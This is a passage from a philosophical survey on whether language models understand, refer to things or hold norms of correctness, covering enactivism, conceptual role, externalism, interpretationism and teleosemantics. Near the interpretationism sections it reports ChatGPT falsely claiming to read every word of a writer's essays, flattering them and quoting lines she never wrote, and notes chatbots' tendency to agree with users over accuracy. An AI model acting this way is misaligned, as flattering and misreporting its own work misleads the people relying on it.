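Barandiaran and Almendros support their verdict on norms by claiming that a language model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never "realizes" its mistake unless someone prompts it. Experiments can test this claim about what models do, and it is false of reasoning models, which write out a series of steps before they answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting them in the required format. During training, the model began to re-examine its earlier steps without being told to. In one case, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "wait" and re-evaluated what it had done. Later reasoning models also do this. One might write that 17 times 24 is 418, then correct the figure to 408 and carry on, without a new message from the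 user. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves mention elsewhere in their paper that developers now often build self-evaluation into such models.

The word "wait" is not good evidence by itself that a model is correcting a mistake. The model might write it before a step that was already right, or go over a mistake and repeat it. Better evidence would be that it replaces wrong answers with right ones more often than the reverse. Reasoning models miss many of their mistakes, as people do, but Barandiaran and Almendros made the stronger claim that models "never" catch them.

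Enactivists could reply that R1-Zero checks its work only because checking led to rewards, so the standard of correctness still came from its developers. This would save their conclusion about where the norms come from, but it would also mean that the conclusion never depended on whether models corrected themselves. If failing to notice mistakes was evidence that a model had no norms of its own, noticing them should be at least weak evidence that it has some.

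A child may also learn to check her sums because a teacher marks them. An enactivist will say that the child comes to care about getting them right, or at least about what the teacher thinks, and that the model cares about neither. That may well be true, but it repeats Haugeland's point, and we can't establish it from a record of corrected sums.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as a "library-that-talks". Training has compressed an enormous amount of human writing into the model, and a user can have a conversation with it. They don't think the model is merely a "stochastic parrot", the phrase some critics use for a system that repeats patterns without understanding them, and they worry that such labels lead people to underestimate what the models can do.

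Some enactivists distinguish actions, which an agent performs for its own purposes, from operations, which are sequences of events that somebody else can interpret as leading to a result. Summarising an essay is an action for a student but an operation for a model. They call the model's output "purpose-structured", because the people who wrote the training text had purposes, and "purpose-bound", because further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. If a user asks for a letter of apology, the model's output will probably include an admission of fault and an offer to make amends, because people write that way when they are sorry, and the model can produce this without being sorry itself.

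On this view, the output's aboutness derives from the training text. The books in a library are about rivers and wars although the library understands nothing, so Barandiaran and Almendros can accept that a model's words are about those things too. The comparison helps less with the question of understanding, because the dispute is over what a system needs in order to write a new letter, and a library can't write one.

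Durt and colleagues try to answer this by looking at how people use language. They asked GPT-3 whether it had had any experiences that seemed strange or unfamiliar, a question taken from a survey about the Covid pandemic. GPT-3 wrote that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. A human respondent could easily have given the same answer, but GPT-3 had no experience of the pandemic.

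Durt and colleagues think this is possible because people's own language follows patterns to a surprising extent. Someone who starts a sentence often has only a vague idea of how it will end. The words so far limit what can come next, and the speaker finds the rest without consciously searching for it. Durt and colleagues compare this to making a collage from existing pieces. A model can learn many of these patterns from text, and readers then supply the missing context and imagine an author.

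Some enactivists reject Bender and Koller's sharp division between form and meaning. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that we can often explain a word's meaning by describing how people use it. Text records part of that use, so a model of text captures part of meaning, "in limited and distorted ways". They argue that patterns in human language explain the models' success better than understanding does, without claiming that no machine could ever understand.

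That argument is more careful than a claim of impossibility, but the two explanations it contrasts may be compatible. A student who learns chemistry from textbooks also relies on patterns that other people put there, and we still say she understands chemistry if she has learned enough about how its ideas are connected to work out things that aren't in the books. The patterns explain why there was something to learn from the text, but not what a model's weights contain after training. We would have to know what the weights contain to tell whether the model is more like the student or the textbook.

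### Talking to a chatbot

If conversation in the full sense requires two autonomous participants, people who chat with a language model are doing something else. Cuffari and colleagues think it is still closer to conversation than to using a tool. People readily do the extra work of making sense of a partner that isn't there. Some users of automatic insulin systems, for example, speak on behalf of the device, although it looks nothing like a person or even a robot. Barandiaran and Almendros compare talking to a chatbot with imagining what an absent friend would say, except that the chatbot's words come from outside the user's mind.

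Cuffari and colleagues are mainly concerned about how this affects the user. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may be getting tired of it, worried about you, or looking for a way to disagree with your version of events without hurting you. A chatbot can keep the same tone all evening. Cuffari and colleagues call this a lack of friction, and they think it matters because people learn and grow by dealing with friction with others. They introduce the term "susceptive sense-making" for the lopsided activity that results, in which the user does more of the meaning-making. The user may also pick up the chatbot's ways of speaking, which originally came from human language.

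Some of this depends on how companies design their products. Cuffari and colleagues acknowledge that developers have tried to make chatbots less flattering, that users can set one up to disagree with them, and that a chatbot will argue with somebody who says the earth is flat. They reply that this isn't the kind of friction a friend provides. If a chatbot and a friend raised the same objection, the difference would be that the friend raised it because he cared what happened to you. So this argument too depends on whether anything matters to the system. It gives people a reason to be careful about replacing their friends with chatbots, but it is not independent evidence that a chatbot doesn't understand them.

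### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, who co-wrote the paper on patterns in language, now thinks that enactivists must change how they treat language models. Froese (2026) points out in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that embodied and enactive theories long implied that only a living being, with a meaningful perspective of its own, could be as good at language as these models are. He says that either language models are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or such competence doesn't require sense-making.

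Froese is responding to *The Blind Spot* (2024), by the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. The book argues that science overlooks the lived experience on which it depends. In a Big Think article shortly before the book came out, Frank gave talk of chatbots "hallucinating" as an example of the blind spot. He wrote that to be alive is to be embedded in experience, and he regarded a chatbot's false statements as statistical errors. According to Froese, the book's chapter on cognition maintains that no AI system comes close to realising relevance, or picking out what matters in a situation. Dreyfus made much the same claim.

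Froese chooses the first option for two reasons. First, he argues that much of the support for the claim about relevance came from AI's past failures. Language models have now overcome the common-sense problem in practice, so it is harder to insist that they are categorically mindless. His other reason is that the second option would weaken the enactive account of people. If a system without sense-making can be this good at language, it is less clear that human cognition is bound up with lived experience, as Frank, Thompson and Gleiser say it is. Froese therefore proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a "distinctive, technologically-mediated embodiment". He wants enactivists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

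This is a considerable change of mind for Froese. In 2019, he co-wrote an essay, *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, whose abstract on PhilPeople expresses doubt that deep neural networks address the problem at a fundamental level. In it, he also agrees with other enactivists that things are intrinsically meaningful to living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. An earlier version of his paper with Durt and Fuchs was titled *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. The three had already written that if producing meaningful language were as closely tied to understanding as Searle, Dreyfus and others supposed, the success of language models might justify attributing understanding to the models. They avoided that conclusion by denying the close tie, whereas Froese now accepts the tie and something close to the conclusion.

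The main difficulty with the first option is the definition of sense-making. A language model is a sense-maker in the enactive sense only if some things are good or bad for its continuation and it regulates itself accordingly. Its fluency doesn't show that it meets these conditions. Froese could say that only organic sense-making has to be linked to survival, but then he needs to explain what sense-making is without that link. If it is only the ability to respond appropriately to context, Searle's opponents were already willing to credit computers with that without appealing to enactivism.

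The second option is less damaging than Froese suggests, because it doesn't have to separate competence from sense-making altogether. A model might owe its competence to the sense-making of the people who wrote its training text, much as a satnav can plan a route that nobody has ever taken but still depends on surveyors who went out and mapped the roads. *Active inference goes to school* similarly argues that even if language models were genuine cognitive agents, this would do little to undermine embodied theories, because the models' understanding would still be grounded in human experience. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* adds that a lack of embodied experience is in some ways an advantage for a model, which can train on vast amounts of data much faster. Children don't learn to speak like that, so a theory of how they learn could be correct even if it is wrong about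 machines.

Defenders of the second option could also deny that the models have the competence in question. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* distinguishes formal competence (a command of grammar, vocabulary and the patterns of text) from functional competence (the use of language in goal-directed and socially accountable activity). A model might have formal competence but only part of functional competence. The distinction is useful, but it can easily hide a change of subject. If functional competence means giving apt advice about a wine stain or a legal contract, models already have a good deal of it. If it means being answerable to other people for what one says, a model may lack it however good its advice is, but that is a different question from Dreyfus's, which was whether a machine could tell what was relevant.

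Even so, enactivists who take the second option and accept that a system can choose apt words without sense-making have to explain what sense-making contributes when an adult chooses her words. Durt and colleagues concede that much of ordinary speech follows patterns and unfolds without conscious control. An enactivist can answer that the speaker's concerns guide the conversation, as when the host reassures her guest because she doesn't want him to feel bad. That plausibly explains why she speaks, but not why a system without such concerns couldn't understand the words she uses.

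## The view that use and community give a model's words meaning

The host in the last example could want to reassure her guest only because she had concerns of her own, but the word "carpet" had its meaning before she was born. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a word's meaning doesn't depend on the body or needs of whoever uses it. Some think it depends on how concepts relate to one another, and others on a community's history of using the word. A third group thinks a speaker means whatever we would take it to mean in the best explanation of its behaviour.

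### Postage stamps and prime numbers

A typical postage stamp is a small piece of sticky paper, but Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a stamp doesn't have to be small, sticky or made of paper. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, and some stamps are already just barcodes. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill argue that the things the word refers to can't determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards arrived, people who knew this could tell at once that they might use one to buy stamps.

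On the conceptual-role view, "postage stamp" gets most of its meaning from its links with concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. The view is even more attractive for "prime number" or "justice", since nobody learns those words by having someone point at what they refer to. People can also think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although there isn't one to refer to. Piantadosi and Hill borrow another example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation *f* = *ma*. Most people who use it can't say what a force ultimately is, but they know that pushing a trolley twice as hard makes it accelerate twice as fast.

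If this is right, a text-only model's lack of senses doesn't prevent its words from having meaning. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered already has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill think text is a good source for such relations between concepts because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention that a record of a single quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct how a physical system with several dimensions behaves. This doesn't show that text is such a record, but it is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about how much a learner could recover from a source that looks poor.

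Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role, and they accept that the octopus on its cable doesn't know what a coconut looks like. They compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O and so couldn't pick it out by its chemistry. "Water" meant something before chemists discovered the formula, and the discovery enriched the concept. So a model could have some of a word's meaning without having all of it. But the comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because someone who knows no chemistry can still find the water on a table, while the octopus has no way to find the coconut.

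### Three people at a round table

The same pattern of relations can fit different things. Suppose a learner has a text with only three names, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and one relation word, $R$. The text says $R(x,y)$, $R(y,z)$ and $R(z,x)$. The writer was describing Ana, Ben and Cal, who are sitting at a round table, and meant "sits immediately to the left of" by $R$. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three people, and three of them make every sentence true:

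| Name | What the writer meant | Everyone moved round one place | Everyone moved round two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| $y$ | Ben | Cal | Ana |
| $z$ | Cal | Ana | Ben |

A learner who knew every relation among these symbols still couldn't tell who $x$ was, even with the meaning of $R$ supplied.

One reply is that real structures are lopsided. Suppose Ben is the only one wearing a hat, and the text adds that $y$ is $H$ and the other two are not. If $H$ means "is wearing a hat", only the writer's interpretation now fits. A language has tens of thousands of words with very uneven connections. "Water" is linked to drinking, drowning, rain and boiling, and no other word has quite the same set of links. In 1963, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that almost all large networks lack the round table's kind of symmetry.

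Piantadosi and Hill cite a practical example that supports this reply, although they use it for a different purpose. Researchers aligned word vectors learned separately from two languages well enough to translate between them, without giving the program any matched words. If many different alignments had fitted equally well, the program would have had no way to find the right one. But the procedure only matched words with other words. Speakers of both languages had been writing about much the same world, and nothing in the procedure connected either set of words to that world.

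Lopsidedness also helps only if the meaning of $H$ is fixed. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about language. In the example, let $x$ be Ben, $y$ be Cal and $z$ be Ana, and let $H$ mean "has someone in a hat immediately to their left". Cal has Ben on his left, so $y$ is $H$. Neither of the others has someone in a hat immediately to their left, so every sentence in the text is true again.

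This works for any structure, however lopsided. Let $I$ be the intended interpretation and $\pi$ any rule that swaps the objects around, one for one. For each name $n$ and each predicate $P$, define a new interpretation:

$$I'(n) = \pi(I(n)), \qquad I'(P) = \{\pi(d) : d \in I(P)\}$$

The name now refers to the object swapped in for its old referent, and the predicate applies to the objects swapped in for those it applied to before. So "$n$ is $P$" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. The same method works for relations.

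The obvious objection is that "has someone in a hat immediately to their left" is a perverse meaning for a simple word. The philosopher David Lewis developed this objection into a theory that some properties are more natural than others, and that the right interpretation assigns words the more natural ones where possible. If Lewis is right, a large and lopsided body of text might narrow down reference a great deal. Otherwise, something outside the text has to connect "hat" with hats. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* accepts that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by rules of use, needs some interaction with the world.

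The swapping argument applies to people as well as machines, because a person's thoughts also form a structure that somebody could reinterpret in the same way. This gives us reason to look for whatever else fixes reference in people, and then to ask whether a model has it too. Causal contact is the natural candidate, and a model may have some of it second-hand.

Conceptual role is more useful for explaining understanding, at least in the weaker sense of being able to use information appropriately. As Piantadosi and Hill say, it is an empirical question how much of the right structure a model has. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick also wants to settle this by studying models' representations rather than by thought experiments alone. But a system could have a detailed concept of thirst without needing to drink, so we can't infer from its conceptual roles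 whether anything matters to it.

### Elms, beeches and borrowed names

Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches when they use it. Putnam used this example to argue that a word's reference can depend on other people. Most of us use "beech" for whatever tree experts would call a beech.

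He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But people on Earth were referring to H₂O and people on Twin Earth to XYZ. As Mandelkern and Linzen note, speakers on both planets draw the same inferences from "water", so inferences alone can't determine what it refers to. Externalists conclude that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

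The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. A baby's parents choose a name and use it with their friends, who use it with other people, and eventually someone who has never met the child can use the name to refer to them. This chain can preserve reference even when people pass on no accurate information. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Luke, the friend whose text message credited Peano with Gödel's proof, has read just one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake. Luke's only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel, but he is still wrong about Peano rather than right about Gödel, because the chain behind the name he picked up goes back to Peano.

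A model's training text contains names with the same history. So Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to a community whose use of "apple" and "Peano" traces back to apples and Peano, not whether it has seen an apple or met Peano. They don't claim to have proved that a model does belong to such a community. To make the idea more plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen think most people would accept that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano.

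Izzy's case illustrates how reference could survive the loss of the senses. But Izzy is a person who presumably wants to get out, so his case gives much less reason to think that a system without wants or intentions could refer to anything.

### Whether a speaker has to intend to use a word as others do

Kripke thought a speaker needed an intention of this kind. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, quotes his condition that someone who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. The name then refers to the aardvark, even though the speaker got it from talk about the emperor.

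Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated, because young children use names successfully without thinking about linguistic communities. The children may have only an implicit intention to use names as other people do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have that too.

Ostertag thinks that without such intentions, a word's history can't explain its reference. Every sample of water that people have called "water" also contained oxygen, so the word's history traces back to oxygen as much as to water. Appealing to chemists doesn't help, because whenever they are in the presence of water, they are in the presence of oxygen too. They also use the word differently in different experiments, depending on how pure a sample they need.

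This is a serious problem for the claim that history alone fixes what "water" refers to, but it applies to people's words as well. Something must have settled that English speakers were talking about water and not oxygen, and a model might inherit that result, just as Luke inherited "Peano" without having to settle anything. Kripke's condition is the greater obstacle because it concerns how a word passes from one user to the next. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models have referential intentions, or if using a word as others do isn't essential to reference, but he doubts that either is true.

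Another response is to revise externalism. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, applies Kripke's version of it to AI systems. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think these systems' words can refer, but that standard versions of externalism are too centred on human beings to explain how. Cappelen and Dever suggest, among other things, giving more weight to how readers would understand the output. The difficulty is that readers would understand a sentence equally well if the wind had happened to write it in the sand.

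### Photocopiers and parrots

A machine that intends nothing can still produce words that refer. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald give an example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

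But a photocopier only reproduces sentences, while a model writes new ones. Lederman and Mahowald consider a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with names drawn at random from the human-written text it has been given. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it means something, even if nobody has thought it before, because the program preserved the structure of the original. If a program instead picked words at random and happened to produce a sensible sentence, each word would have a meaning, but the sentence as a whole would not, because it would be a fluke. They argue that a language model is more like the name-swapping program. It reliably produces intelligible text because people trained it on intelligible text, and it would almost certainly produce gibberish if they had trained it on gibberish.

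On this account, when a parrot has learned to say "Peano" from a logician, its squawk can refer to Peano in the way that the photocopy refers to Shakespeare. Unlike the ants in the sand, the parrot got the word from someone who was using it to refer to Peano. The claim is only about the word, and doesn't imply that the parrot is talking about Peano, which would sound absurd.

In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), the linguists Baggio and Murphy reject that distinction. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people, rather than words, refer to things. The word "lion" doesn't pick out any particular lion, but a person can pick one out by saying "that lion". Baggio and Murphy also think that externalism suits only a narrow range of words, mostly names and kinds of thing such as water. It is hard to say what object "democracy" would trace back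 to. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a language model doesn't seem to be anywhere in particular.

Baggio and Murphy are right that a theory of names is not a theory of language. But they also want to say that a model's biography of Peano is true in some places and false in others. They suggest that the biography could be about Peano even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. This would be nearly as good as reference for the walker who read that they should drink some water, since the advice would be about water either way.

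Baggio and Murphy also ask us to imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. It could be just as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think we would obviously learn nothing of philosophical importance from this, but an externalist can draw a useful lesson. If the two models ended up with the same weights, only the words of the one trained on Wikipedia would refer. Externalists already accept a similar result in the Twin Earth case. But then whether a model's words refer makes no difference to what the model can do, so their reference can't be evidence that it understands them.

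### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: that chatbots produce meaningful language, that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim.

Stone and Stojnić argue from mistakes that people make. In one example, Dr X means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse, who carries out a test on a patient at four. The nurse can fairly say that they followed Dr X's instructions. Similarly, a tennis player who says "bat" when she meant to say "racket" has still said "bat". Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that a concept activates several related words and that the wrong one is sometimes selected. Stone and Stojnić conclude that this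 selection process and the word's history determine which word someone has said, whatever the speaker intended.

These cases show that a particular word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend. But Dr X and the tennis player both intended to say something, and had said what they intended many times before. The claim that a system could produce meaningful language without ever having intended anything goes further. The photocopier supports that claim better than the slips do, because it has no intentions.

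Stone and Stojnić also have a practical argument. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them and said it was reading "every word", but it quoted lines that she hadn't written. Anyone who objects that ChatGPT's claims were false assumes that its sentences had their ordinary meanings. Someone who denies that the output means anything can say only that it tends to mislead people who read it as English, which is a possible but cumbersome way to say that ChatGPT got her essays wrong.

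Externalism gives a fairly good case that a model's words refer, at least derivatively, but not that the model understands them. Lederman and Mahowald say they are open to the idea that models have no semantic understanding, since a photocopier can produce meaningful words without any. A photocopier can also do this without anything mattering to it.

### Marion Starlight and the intentional stance

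Names a model makes up are hard to explain as derivative reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. This sounds like Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the model couldn't have inherited the name's reference from its training text.

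Lederman and Mahowald find problems with tracing the name's reference to the people who rated the model's answers, the developers, the user or the reader. For example, they think that if a program had produced the same prompt by chance, the reply would still have been about Robespierre, even though no user would have intended anything by the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him.

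Whether that explanation could be literally true depends on what intentions are. Daniel Dennett thought that we attribute them by taking what he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from its code or the physics of its chips, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts what a system will do, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. He thought that people have no original intentionality beyond this either.

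Lederman and Mahowald call the general view interpretationism. They add that an explanation by beliefs and desires must be simple enough and must predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts its fall no better than gravity does. But when a woman buys a coffee, her desire for coffee explains it far more simply than a description of all her cells would, and nearly as accurately. A language model seems closer to the woman than to the apple. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, we can predict that it will say Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer. That prediction would be hard to work out from the model's weights.

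Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should take cases like this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't claim that interpretationism is true. This case is rather weak evidence, because they report a single reply and say that much more work would be needed to find out how reliable the behaviour is. One of the clues is also odd. GPT-4 said that Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet defending the rights of the third estate, but the best-known such pamphlet was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. The model might have had Robespierre in mind and made a mistake, or it might have put together a plausible revolutionary without settling on anyone. Asking further questions, as an interpretationist would recommend, could help to decide between these.

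### Searle's objection to interpretationism

Searle thought that Dennett's approach confused having a mind with behaving as if one did. We say that an automatic door knows when to open, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. In his 1980 paper, Searle argued that we naturally describe tools as though they had purposes because they are extensions of our own. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats could be said to have beliefs. Searle saw this as a reason to reject the whole approach, because he thought a theory of the mind should explain how people differ from thermostats.

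An interpretationist can reply that thermostats and people differ only in degree. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold adds almost nothing to saying that its switch has closed, but people are much harder to predict without attributing beliefs to them. An interpretationist can also agree with Searle that the man in the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, because he would stay where he was if someone passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire. But the thermostat example doesn't settle whether there is more to understanding than successful prediction. Searle thinks his understanding of English is a further fact about him, and Dennett thinks there is no such further fact.

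Searle's explanation of why we talk this way about tools also fits chatbots less well than it fits doors. The software behind a railway station sign follows rules that someone wrote, so a designer decided what "delayed" would indicate. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody at OpenAI decided that "those pieces" would refer to Guinzburg's essays. If the phrase gets its aboutness from people, it does so much less directly than the sign does.

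Interpretationists can't simply accept whatever a model claims about itself. If ChatGPT had been reading Guinzburg's essays and trying to help, we would expect it to have quoted lines that were in them. We predict its behaviour better by assuming that it would produce whatever a flattering reader might say. Stone and Stojnić also discuss chatbots' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. If a chatbot says P to people who think P and Q to people who think Q, interpretationists would be wrong by their own standards to attribute a belief in P to it.

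Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that sophisticated models such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They object to starting with the low-level details of how a model computes and concluding that it is "just" a calculation. That objection is reasonable, but Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be. A fluent conversation is not enough to establish such intentions. The case for them has to come from stable patterns across many conversations, including ones in which the user pushes the model towards a different answer.

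If interpretationism is correct and a model's behaviour fits the pattern, it would be reasonable to say that the model understands at least some of what it writes. Its invented names could then refer because it meant them to. Interpretationism also attributes desires to the model, but these don't show that anything matters to it in the sense enactivists mean. A chess program wants to win in the interpretationist sense, because attributing that desire helps us predict its next move, but it is no worse off when it loses.

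## Where the difference between right and wrong use comes from

A chess program is no worse off for losing, but it can still make a bad move because its designers built it to win. It is harder to say what would make a state inside a language model right or wrong. Philosophers ask because a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything. A footprint, for example, can't be wrong about who left it in the way a detective's belief can.

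Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a text-only model that appears when the model processes true sentences about where cities are, such as "Paris is in France" and "Lagos is in Nigeria", but not false ones, such as "Paris is in Peru". Then the pattern appears for "Geneva is in France", although Geneva is in Switzerland. This is an error if the pattern represents truths about where cities are. But Geneva is a French-speaking city with France on almost every side, so people often mention the two together. The pattern may respond to places that are often mentioned together, in which case its response to the Geneva sentence is not an error.

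If the model writes "Geneva is in France", externalists can call the sentence false, just as they would a misprint in an atlas. Calling the sentence false leaves open whether the state inside the model was wrong.

Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says any theory of representation has to deal with it. If a state represents whatever causes it, then the Paris pattern represents anything that is either a true sentence about cities or the sentence "Geneva is in France", and it was right every time. Adding another "or" would remove any other mistake in the same way. So a theory needs a standard that counts only some of a state's causes as the right ones. That standard can't come from the state's meaning, because the meaning is what the theory is trying to explain.

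### Frogs, flies and pellets

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the usual account, that's because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, and the noise didn't. A heart that can't pump has failed, even if it still makes the noise. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed different versions of teleosemantics, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on its function.

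A common example is a frog that flicks its tongue at small dark things flying past, even if they are pellets someone has tossed. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account to explain the frog's mistake. Frogs still snap at small dark things because, in the past, those things were usually flies. If they had usually been pellets, snapping would have done frogs no good and the habit wouldn't have lasted. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed at what snapping is for.

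*Making AI Intelligible* reports Fodor's complaint that functions leave it unclear what a state is about. Whenever an ancestral frog caught a fly, it also caught a small dark thing. Shea can answer that the flies' darkness didn't nourish the frogs, but this still leaves a choice between "fly" and "food". Neander ties the content of a perceptual state to the features it has the function of responding to. On her approach, the frog may have correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing even if it was useless to eat. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if theories of content are meant as scientific explanations. That reply may be enough for frogs, but whether the Paris pattern counts as correct depends on whether its content is "true" or "often written".

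The standard doesn't have to match what usually happens. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is wrong about foxes nearly every time. But rabbits bolt because doing so saved them on the few occasions when there was a fox, so on a selection theory the rabbit's alarm can represent danger even though it is usually false. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may do well to tolerate many false alarms if a single miss could kill it.

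Dretske gave more weight to learning. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on, because pressing it then brings food. A brain state that responds to the light now controls the pressing, and it acquired this function during the rat's lifetime. Learning matters here because, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out, a theory that relies only on evolutionary history will struggle with language models. On Shea's account, the standard for right and wrong use can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's persistence.

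### Keeping oneself going

According to *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life, enactivists look instead at whether an organism's activity is good or bad for its continued existence. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed a similar idea into an organisational theory of function. In it, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system's organisation and that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part. The system must also make different parts that contribute in different ways. A heart qualifies because it supplies blood to a body that keeps the heart alive. A candle flame helps to sustain itself but doesn't qualify, because it has no distinct parts with different jobs.

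The Paris pattern has no function on this theory, because the model's answers do nothing to maintain the model.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) relies on the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who argued that nothing in a symbol itself settles whether someone has applied it correctly. The paper draws the more general conclusion that living systems can supply a standard of correct use but computation can't, because, as Searle also claimed, computation exists only relative to an observer. But training physically changes a computer's memory, whether or not anybody describes the machine as computing. That leaves open whether such a process can set a standard.

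The self-maintenance view has trouble with true beliefs that harm people. A climber who knows exactly how far she could fall may freeze, while one who wrongly thinks the drop is short climbs on safely. If a belief were right whenever it helped someone survive, the second climber would have the right belief. A defender can reply that the standard applies to a climber's general ability to judge heights, which usually keeps her alive by being accurate. A selection theorist can similarly reply that this ability usually kept her ancestors alive by being accurate.

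That reply doesn't cover people who deliberately act against their own survival. A hunger striker knows what not eating will do to her, and her reasoning may be sound. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that self-sustaining habits can also set norms, because a person's actions help preserve the identity those habits make up. They give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write a paper correctly because being a philosopher is part of who he is. In the same way, the hunger striker may be preserving her identity as a campaigner while harming her body.

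This explains how people can have goals that conflict with survival, but it doesn't explain what makes a belief true. Suppose a philosopher has defended a theory for thirty years and a student shows her a proof that it is false. Accepting the proof might destroy her sense of who she is, but that doesn't make the theory true. If her identity includes caring about the truth, that would explain why she wants to get things right, but the standard for getting them right would still have to come from somewhere else.

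### Five things that people call grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* looks for the standard in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | An example with "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The word and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | The word and a remembered view of the Seine |
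| Relational | A word and other words | "Paris" and "capital of France" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say | Checking that both mean the city in France and not Paris, Texas |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | The word and a database entry with the city's population |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A remembered view of the Seine is a representation, so we can ask what makes it a view of Paris rather than of a film set. The same question arises for Harnad's proposal, which connects words to sensory representations. He could say that the city caused the memory, but then the causal connection to the city provides the grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist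 entirely in the inferences people make with them.

On this account, a state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must also use the state because of that information, and the state must have the function of carrying it. Language models get their information second-hand, but most people can think about enriched uranium with only second-hand information.

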